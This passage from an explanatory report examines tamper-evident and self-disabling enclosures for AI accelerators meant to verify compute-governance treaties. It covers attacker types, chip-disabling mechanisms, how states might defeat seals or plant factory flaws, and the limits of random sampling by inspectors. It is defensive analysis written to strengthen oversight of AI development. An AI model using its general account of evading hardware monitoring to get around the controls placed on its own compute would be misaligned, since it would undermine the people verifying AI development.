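Tamper evidence doesn't help against a state that no longer cares whether anyone knows. A government could promise not to exceed a limit, then withdraw from the treaty, remove the guarantee processors and use the accelerators freely. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responding enclosure that would permanently disable the accelerator before anyone could remove the controls.

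They list several ways to disable a chip. A charged capacitor, which could be added to existing designs, could burn out critical circuits. The maker could instead build thousands of one-time switches into the chip that make it unusable when triggered. A more experimental idea is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. All three go much further than hardware security modules, which erase a key and leave the circuit intact.

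If an owner wants to protect a valuable model from thieves, the enclosure should instead erase the data and keys when it detects tampering, and the owner needs to know that it has done so. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, and that staff investigate any that miss a signal. Johnston and Warner proposed much the same for intrusion alarms.

#### Keys made from the enclosure

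A third version uses a physical unclonable function (PUF) to derive the key from the enclosure itself, so an accelerator in a damaged enclosure can no longer sign valid attestations. Petrie and Aarne regard this as a mixture of evidence and response, and like the fact that it needs no battery. They also see three problems:

- Measuring the enclosure and calculating the key might take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds. The enclosure might therefore need active sensors as well, which would need power.
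- The key exists briefly in the device's circuits whenever the device uses it, so an attacker who reached those circuits without damaging the enclosure might read it.
- Losing the key stops an accelerator from working only if the key protects something that the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. One employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy, which might then unlock every captured chip.

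The leak would matter much less for verification. Someone could run the opened accelerator with the leaked firmware, but it couldn't produce a valid signature, so an inspector would know something had happened to it.

### From one chip to a whole rack

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or an entire rack. Petrie and Aarne also consider treating a whole data centre as the enclosure. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop, because they don't have to fit closely around each type of accelerator. They can also match standard server rack sizes.

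A small enclosure around the chip protects it starting early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for cutting and rewiring circuits. An enclosure around a whole rack has a much larger surface to defend, and one successful entry exposes every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, so that an attacker has to get laboratory tools past the outer enclosure before starting on the inner one.

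Repairs also limit how large an enclosure can be. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year. An enclosure around one accelerator then has a 95% chance of staying shut that year, but for a rack of 72, the chance that none needs repair is about 2.5%. The operator could install spares and leave failed accelerators in place. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

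### Who would attack the hardware

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four situations in which someone might attack a flexHEG. The demands on the enclosure vary a great deal between them.

| Purpose | Likely attacker | Accelerators to attack | What the enclosure has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to avoid discovery | A limited number | Leave evidence for random inspections |
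| Checking a treaty | A state cheating in secret | A large number | Leave evidence that survives a state's best efforts |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may cheat openly | Thousands or even millions | Disable the accelerator |
| Protecting a model from theft | A spy or a rogue employee | Possibly just one | Erase the keys before anyone can read them |

They expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of the others might report it. But in their own example, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify its cars to cheat emissions tests, and the company kept this up for years.

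A state could put hundreds of specialists to work in secret, or thousands if it had openly abandoned the treaty. It might also help design the hardware that is supposed to restrain it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design towards an enclosure that a particular kind of laser could penetrate. Inspectors could then scan every enclosure and find that each matched the agreed design.

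Ansari sorts attackers by ability:

- **Commercial firms** would mostly attack software, for instance by exploiting weak firmware checks or disguising one kind of work as another. Existing techniques can in principle deal with this.
- **Well-funded groups in permissive countries** could add selective physical attacks. Commercial equipment is enough to disturb a chip's voltage or infer its secrets from its power use.
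- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and rewire its circuits. Ansari thinks they could not afford to do this to thousands of chips, and considers it more dangerous that a state might plant a flaw at the design or manufacturing stage, which would then spread to a whole production run.

#### The case for an IAEA-style standard

Ansari concludes from these tiers that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Cheating only has to cost firms and non-state groups more than complying, while an attack by a state has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as the IAEA expects of its seals. Ansari credits the comparison to the earlier report by Aarne and colleagues.

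Petrie and Aarne take a similar view of how much security is enough. They want cheating to take enough effort and carry enough risk that it isn't worthwhile for most actors, with intelligence agencies, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers adding to the risk. They say the Biological Weapons Convention made cheating less worthwhile in this way. The example is discouraging because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to it.

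Requiring hardware to show evidence of tampering is more realistic than requiring perfect security, which nobody could demonstrate. It also removes the need for hardware that destroys itself. But it works only while a state stays in the treaty and lets inspectors in, so it can't secure a promise meant to outlast the treaty.

The argument also relies on physical attacks being too expensive to repeat thousands of times, but Ansari gives no cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne, however, think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost of defeating each further device is hard to estimate. A state that found a hardware weakness could set up a routine process for exploiting it. At Los Alamos, working out an attack on a seal took much longer than repeating it, although seals are far simpler than chip enclosures.

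Agreement among these publications is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group wrote most of them. Petrie worked on both the flexHEG report and the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues. Gabriel Kulp co-led the workshop report and was lead author of RAND's. Ansari's review comes from outside this group but largely summarises its work and reports no hardware tests. The protection that O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem might have to withstand attacks by states.

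### Objections

#### Cost, cooling and repair

Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an increase in data-centre costs of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. These figures are limits for designers to work within. Nobody can say what a flexHEG would cost until someone has built one.

Cooling will probably account for part of the cost. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that surrounds the plate has to let coolant or air through. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they propose filling the openings with metal foam and using radio waves to detect any change in its shape. They report no tests of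 either idea.

Repairs could be a bigger obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many such faults may not require anyone to open a server, but an operator of that size can't wait for an inspector whenever a server does need opening. If technicians open enclosures without an inspector, a cheater can describe tampering as maintenance. New Jersey's voting machines had the same weakness.

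False alarms would annoy operators even if the enclosure only recorded them. If the enclosure responded by destroying the accelerator, false alarms would be very expensive, because the owner would have to buy another. A bank with copies of its keys in other modules can recover when one module erases them.

#### Foreign distrust

Ansari considers the main objection to disabling chips remotely to be political. A few states, above all the United States, control the supply of advanced chips. If those states could also switch off chips they had already sold, they would gain leverage over every country that had bought them. The IAEA, by comparison, can't shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues have proposed requiring several governments to consent before a chip is disabled, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

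Petrie and Aarne recognise the danger too. A state might hide a flaw in a rival's guarantee processors that would disable the rival's accelerators in a crisis. It could also introduce small errors that slowed the rival's research without revealing the cause, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Publishing the design would help, but a buyer would still have to verify that the delivered chips matched it.

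Tamper evidence is easier for a suspicious buyer to accept, because a seal can't switch anything off. The buyer may still object to the inspections. Ansari adds that monitoring can expose commercial and strategic secrets, and that a corrupt government or a dominant company could abuse control over computing.

#### Missing the target

Even perfect enclosures would protect only the accelerators inside them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether the method can work at that scale. If it does, developers could train them on unmonitored chips spread across many sites.

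Chip production may also spread to more companies and countries. The proposals assume that a few companies in the United States and allied countries can be made to build in the controls, but China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari warns that the hardware could take so long to develop that the manufacturers who adopt it no longer dominate the market.

#### What the chip makers say

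The industry has objected to tracking rather than enclosures. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed a US bill called the Chip Security Act and described its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could locate a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Even if he is right, being able to locate a chip is not evidence that anyone can build a tamper-evident enclosure for an accelerator.

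### What exists in late 2026

#### Prototypes and budgets

Some of the parts exist separately. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside, which can help identify the kind of work it is doing. They also counted four security modules from IBM and Private Machines that were on sale in 2025 with the highest US rating for physical protection, but none is designed to enclose an accelerator.

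In an April 2026 review of verification methods, Ansari classed flexHEGs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated only physical inspection of data centres as ready for use.

Petrie and Aarne think $10 million to $100 million would pay for a working system compatible with leading accelerators. Their plan starts with a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure, which they expect to take two to ten person-years if the team can adapt existing methods. They estimate another 12 to 44 person-years for the guarantee processor, about 24 for developing the records of each computation, and 14 or more for the automatic checks. They want outside attackers to test the enclosure before anyone relies on it.

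Adapting seals, locks and cameras for the enclosure would take two to ten person-years, which makes the enclosure one of the least labor-intensive parts of the plan, although everything else depends on it. Petrie and Aarne treat an enclosure that could resist an openly hostile state as a separate project, and suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

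#### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The congressional committee behind the bill said it would require location verification, but ZDNet Korea reports that the approved version did not force companies to install location tracking or a way to disable chips remotely.

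*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill as requiring exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. A tamper-evident enclosure could presumably qualify as a physical measure, but the quoted text doesn't require one.

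Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could bring chips back for the count. ABACC's unannounced nuclear inspections are meant to prevent this kind of cheating.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but had not yet done so that year. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable adds that the committee's version would have the department study further safeguards, which might one day include tamper-evident hardware.

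#### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to a service that Nvidia operates. It also uses attestation on the two newest generations of accelerator to confirm that the parts are genuine and correctly configured. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 accelerators.

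TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for breaking the rules. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest customer show where its chips are, but neither article mentions an enclosure or seal to stop a dishonest customer from interfering with the hardware. TecnoAndroid also notes that the number of accelerators covered doesn't measure how well the system prevents smuggling.

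A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent accelerators in another country without importing any. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this. The rule concerns access to computing power, so a seal on the accelerator would do little to enforce it.

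None of these US measures, as described in late 2026, requires tamper evidence. International agreements are further off. Ansari found in April that proposals for treaties on AI computing were still conceptual or in early negotiation and relied on verification hardware that did not yet exist.

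## Whether the seal findings apply to AI chips

None of the proposals for enclosing accelerators reports a test of how often inspectors would miss a skilled attack. Anyone who wants an estimate has to infer it from other devices, and seals have the most published figures. However, the Los Alamos team did not attack any accelerators, and the chip proposals mention its results only in passing, if at all.

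Johnston and Maerli's warning about borrowing equipment built for a different job also applies to failure rates. The median of 43 seconds is for defeating straps, labels and other seals, so it can't serve as an estimate for a steel box full of sensors. It makes more sense to ask whether the causes of those failures would also be present in a data centre.

### Reasons to expect the same failures

The Los Alamos attackers practised on sample seals before their timed attempts. A state that owns 100,000 accelerators could likewise destroy some for practice, though it would have to explain the destroyed chips to inspectors who keep a list. But accelerators also break in normal use, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne) accepts that a cheating company could pass off a small number as lost.

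The state also has time. Johnston and Maerli point out that guards at a nuclear store respond to an alarm within seconds or minutes, whereas treaty inspectors may not find evidence of cheating until months afterwards, and their superiors will then analyse it at length. Defeating a typical seal doesn't take months, but defeating a chip enclosure might, so long gaps between inspections could matter more for accelerators than they did for seals.

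A state can also draw on its intelligence services. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, cites a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models. The RAND report found that few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable intelligence services.

Identical products share their weaknesses. Once Johnston's team had worked out how to defeat one seal, defeating another of the same design typically cost a few cents. Similarly, a flaw in the design of a chip's security feature is present in every chip made to that design, so an attacker can reuse a method that exploits it. Ansari lists a series of published attacks on one such feature, Intel's SGX, which isolates protected code inside a processor.

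Chips are harder to fix than seals, too. A shipping company with a weak strap can buy a different one next month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security features on an AI chip are unusually hard to improve, because the same chip has to run the AI work and check it. Improving the security might mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which its maker has commercial reasons to avoid. Without a major effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips, these features will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. The report's alternative is to put the checks on separate hardware designed only for checking.

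### Reasons to expect better results

#### Chips can monitor themselves

An accelerator has a power supply, so its enclosure can monitor continuously for break-ins and erase a key when it detects one. The inspector then checks a digital signature instead of judging whether a scratch is suspicious. Many seal failures involved careless or untrained people, and those findings mostly don't apply to a signature check.

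The seal findings apply almost directly to the tamper-evident enclosure that Petrie and Aarne would build first, because someone would have to inspect its seals and locks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that self-destruct when someone breaks the enclosure as moderately feasible and one to five years away. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on visual inspection, or on keys stored in chips that their owner can physically attack.

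Electronic seals did little better than mechanical ones at Los Alamos, but the team tested too few of them for this to be strong evidence against self-monitoring enclosures. Hardware security modules are a closer comparison, and their record is better. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the top-rated modules now on sale, though someone did break an older IBM coprocessor. They add that manufacturers publish little about the modules' protections. There may therefore be no known breaks partly because few outsiders have tried, or because few have reported success.

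Hardware that monitors itself can still be defeated in some of the old ways. An intruder can go around the sensors, as researchers did with certified payment terminals, or wait until the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware is vulnerable if its safeguards stop working whenever it loses power, which is a concern for accelerators in a warehouse or on a ship. They recommend several detection methods that check and trigger each other, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. This should make an attack harder, but the added sensors also cause more false alarms.

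#### Cheating means altering many chips

Advocates such as Ansari argue that altering thousands of chips one by one would cost too much even for a state. Petrie and Aarne say whether that is true depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. Neither source gives figures for any of these.

Whether altering AI chips in large numbers is practical depends on whether the attack stays a laboratory procedure or becomes routine work at a bench. Suppose, for illustration, that a technician needs a full day to alter one accelerator. A team of 100 could alter 10,000 in 100 working days, which is slow but well within a government's means. If one attempt in ten wrecks the accelerator, the team would also have about 1,100 wrecks to explain. If each attempt instead needs a week on a rare laboratory machine, the plan becomes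 far less practical. Attacks on seals became routine, but nobody outside classified programmes knows whether attacks on chip enclosures would.

The number of chips a cheater needs is also uncertain. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days, and Meta used about eight times as many for Llama 3. Those numbers are about 2% and 16% of a 100,000-chip fleet. Matching the largest current models would take more chips, while modifying an existing model might take far fewer.

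A state that plants a flaw at the factory isn't hindered by the number of chips, because the production line copies the flaw for it. Inspectors would struggle to find such a flaw. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so dismantling a few dozen chips and finding no flaw doesn't show that the rest are sound.

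#### A cheater can't afford to be caught

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that treaty verification reverses a common complaint in computer security, that defenders have to stop every attack while the attacker has to succeed only once. A state that has agreed to monitoring and cheats in secret is defeated if it is caught once, so it will exploit a gap only when the risk of detection is low.

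This is a good reason not to demand perfect tamper evidence, but only if getting caught leads to consequences. Johnston and Maerli noted that nuclear safeguards had no penalties fixed in advance. A state accused of tampering because one enclosure looked odd would probably blame a careless technician.

#### Most seal attacks had countermeasures

Simple, cheap countermeasures existed for 60% of the seal attacks, and they were usually changes to how people fitted and inspected the seals. Inspectors can change what they look for without altering the hardware, and a treaty body with full-time inspectors might adopt such changes more readily than Johnston's clients did.

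The figure is less encouraging when the attacker is a state. Johnston's team could suggest countermeasures because it had devised the attacks itself. A state that finds a way into an enclosure will keep it secret, so inspectors won't know which countermeasure they need. If they find out and the fix requires changing the enclosure, someone may have to open and refit every unit in the fleet. Both governments would presumably have to agree, and the refitting would give the owner a chance to tamper.

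### A sampling calculation

Inspectors can't examine every accelerator closely, so most plans have them check a random sample. The following example uses four assumptions, none of them based on measurements of real enclosures:

- The state has altered 10% of a large fleet.
- Inspectors check 500 units chosen at random.
- They notice an altered unit 5% of the time, and each unit gives them a separate chance.
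- They wrongly reject 1% of untouched units.

A randomly chosen unit has a 10% × 5% = 0.5% chance of being altered and noticed. The chance that inspectors notice at least one altered unit is therefore

*1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%.*

Inspectors who miss 19 out of 20 altered units would still probably find at least one, which makes sampling attractive even when tamper evidence is poor. Their chance of finding one depends heavily on how much of the fleet the state has to alter, as the same calculation shows for smaller shares.

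| Share of the fleet altered | Chance of noticing at least one in 500 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

At 2%, roughly DeepSeek's share of a 100,000-unit fleet, the state would more likely than not escape detection in a single inspection. Inspectors would need to check about 2,500 units to raise the chance of detection back to 92%.

#### Adding the false alarms

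The sample in the main example contains about 50 altered units and 450 untouched ones. On average, inspectors will correctly flag 2.5 of the altered units and wrongly flag 4.5 of the untouched ones, so most of the seven units they flag will be untouched.

An honest state would have five suspect units on average, all of them false alarms. A single inspection can hardly distinguish seven from five. If the treaty body accused a state only when at least ten units in the sample looked suspicious, it would wrongly accuse an honest state about 3% of the time but would accuse the cheating state only about 17% of the time. So inspectors have a 92% chance of picking out an altered unit but a much lower chance of being able to show that it was altered.

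A laboratory could close much of this gap, because it would have to examine only about seven units. If it could reliably tell altered units from unaltered ones, the chance of a confirmed detection would return to 92%. If it recognised only half of the altered units, the chance would be about 71%.

#### When every unit fails in the same way

The calculation also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting each altered unit, which may be its least realistic assumption. If the state uses the same method on every unit, and inspectors don't know what traces it leaves, they will probably miss the tampering every time.

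Suppose instead that 5% is the chance that inspectors know what to look for, and that they recognise every altered unit if they do and none if they don't. Over many such cases, they would still notice an average of 2.5 altered units per inspection, but the chance of noticing any in this case would be only 5%.

| What happens with altered units | Chance with 500 checked | Chance with 5,000 checked |
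|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have a separate 5% chance with each | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Inspectors have a 5% chance of knowing the method | 5% | 5% |
| The method leaves no trace that the inspection can find | 0% | 0% |

In the second case, a larger sample doesn't help, because the inspectors repeat the same mistake. In the third, even checking the whole fleet would find nothing.

The evidence from seals suggests that the second row is often closer to reality than the first. The Los Alamos team graded each attack by the kind of inspection that would reveal it, which makes sense only if repeated uses of an attack leave similar traces. The Sochi sample bottles are a more concrete example. After an insider explained the scheme, nearly every suspect bottle turned out to have marks. Still, workmanship varies, and a technician who alters 4,000 accelerators may make a mistake on some of them. The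 true chance for a real fleet probably lies between the first two rows, but no published test shows where.

#### When one altered unit is enough

Checking a random sample of devices can constrain a state that has to modify a broad range of hardware, but it can't protect a system that a single modified device could compromise. Harack and colleagues make this point about chips with hidden flaws.

In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor would save computing power by encrypting its outgoing data with one key and sharing that key with every device meant to receive the data. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromised one receiver could use the keys it held to read or forge messages from the devices that had shared them. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key, which would make forgery harder but would not stop the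 attacker from reading messages. Random inspection would probably miss the altered device. If one device in 100,000 is altered, a random sample of 500 has a 0.5% chance of including it. Designers therefore have to limit what an attacker can do with one device before they can rely on sampling.

### Testing before deployment

A blind test could estimate the 5%, the most important number in the example. Testers would mix altered enclosures with untouched ones and have inspectors examine them under normal working conditions. If the inspectors missed all of 60 altered units, the true detection rate would probably be below 5%. The testers would also need many untouched units to estimate the false-reject rate.

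Sixty units altered in the same way, however, would test only one method, and an inspection that misses one of them may miss the others for the same reason. Ten units from each of six independent attack teams would be more informative. The teams should have no part in the design and should also try to access the chips during maintenance.

Harack and colleagues recommend developing the verification technology jointly or in the open, with cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Open testing would draw on more people than any one government employs and would let a suspicious state see the results for itself. But an intelligence service that finds a flaw has more to gain by keeping it secret than by claiming a prize.

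### Making each unit different

A random feature on each unit makes the unit harder to replace with a copy. For occasional physical inspections, Harack and colleagues mention the simple method of gluing glitter to the chip and photographing the pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that secure chip identities, based on a private key or a PUF, are one to three years away. It warns that ordinary serial numbers aren't secure against an adversary.

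Glitter stops an intruder from swapping the enclosure, but not from opening the original without disturbing the pattern. To prevent that, the random feature has to cover every way in, as the PUF covers described earlier are designed to do.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chips themselves, for example by building important parts from circuits that the maker can rearrange. An attack that worked on one version would then affect only a fraction of the fleet. How much this helps depends on how many chips the cheater needs. With five equally common versions, a state that has broken one can alter up to 20% of its accelerators. That is enough for a state that needs 10%, but a state that needs half the fleet would have to break three versions. Variety also makes testing more expensive, because each version needs its own attack tests.

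Verification hardware can also be designed to be simple. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips whose features are much larger than a modern accelerator's. A separate checking device made from such chips would be slower, but inspectors could compare it with its published design. They could then worry less about hidden differences inside the accelerator, as long as the device could observe everything that mattered.

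### Following up suspicious units

The sampling example works only if someone can investigate the seven suspect units properly. The IAEA can examine its metal cup seals in Vienna, but a government may be much less willing to let a foreign laboratory take an accelerator that has handled military data. The chip's manufacturer may also object that the laboratory could learn its trade secrets. Ansari describes a proposed top level of AI auditing that includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples, but its proponents say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

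One answer, again an inference from nuclear practice, is to put the tamper evidence in a cheap outer cover that holds no secrets. Inspectors could remove the cover while the owner watched, fit a new one and take the old one to a laboratory, while the owner kept the accelerator. The laboratory could detect marks on the cover but not changes inside the chip, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the laboratory may do and what counts as proof.

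### Inspecting before the harm is done

A training run that takes 56 days can start and finish between two annual inspections. The enclosure may still show evidence of tampering a year later, but by then the state has the model and can copy it. If inspectors arrive at random, on average once every 90 days, they have a 46% chance of visiting at least once during the run. If they arrive on average once every 30 days, the chance is 85%.

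*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, in which inspectors specify the chips they want to see by identifier. The inspections would include storage sites and start soon after the chips are made. The paper also recommends video surveillance at data centres, in storage and in transit. Cameras could shorten the time an attacker has alone with the hardware, provided he can't interfere with them too.

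Harack and colleagues describe a way to ease the deadline. A finished model would stay encrypted until the verifying state released a key, which it could withhold until it had resolved any inconsistencies. The developer would have paid for a model it couldn't yet use, so it would have a reason to answer questions quickly. But hardware would do the encrypting, and a state that had secretly altered that hardware might be able to take an unencrypted copy. Inspectors would therefore need to check the enclosure before the verifying state released the key.

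### Evidence from outside the enclosure

If one secret method can defeat every enclosure, inspectors need evidence that doesn't depend on the enclosures. In the second row of the earlier table, the chance of detection is 5% however many units inspectors check. Adding an independent source with an illustrative 40% chance of exposing the cheating would raise the total to 43%. Even a mediocre second source can therefore raise the chance of detection more than a much larger sample would.

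*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists activity logs kept by the chips as one option, but these logs are not independent of the enclosure. An attacker who gets inside may be able to falsify them too, so a clean log adds little to the evidence from an intact enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne say power use is harder to fake without changing the hardware. A large training run draws a lot of electricity for weeks, so readings from a meter outside the building could contradict a claim that the accelerators were idle. Identifying what the accelerators are computing is much harder. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor readings, but these results came from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work, or published the false alarm rate for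 detecting training from power use alone. Harack and colleagues think electricity data would be more useful for finding data centres that a state hasn't declared.

Network records could show more about what the accelerators were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a cluster as raw evidence of how its owner used it. Others would still have to work out whether the declared work was genuine and allowed, and the method doesn't address hidden computers elsewhere. *Suppressing Side Channels* points out that the recording devices also have to capture nearly all the traffic to be effective. Harack and colleagues warn that shrinking electronics make it easier to smuggle in a small transmitter that bypasses these devices.

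These devices would sit in a building owned by the host state, so they need protection too. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on a system that could be added to existing AI hardware, makes physical security a prerequisite. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the devices were installed and wired correctly, without anyone having to look inside a chip. If the same seals protected the recorders and the accelerators, a state that could defeat them might be able to falsify both kinds of evidence. Inspectors could reduce this risk by protecting the recorders differently or keeping some meters outside the site.

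People are another independent source of evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests giving inspectors broad authority to interview staff and collecting tips. Many people would know if 10,000 accelerators were altered, and any of them could report it even if the enclosures failed to reveal the tampering.
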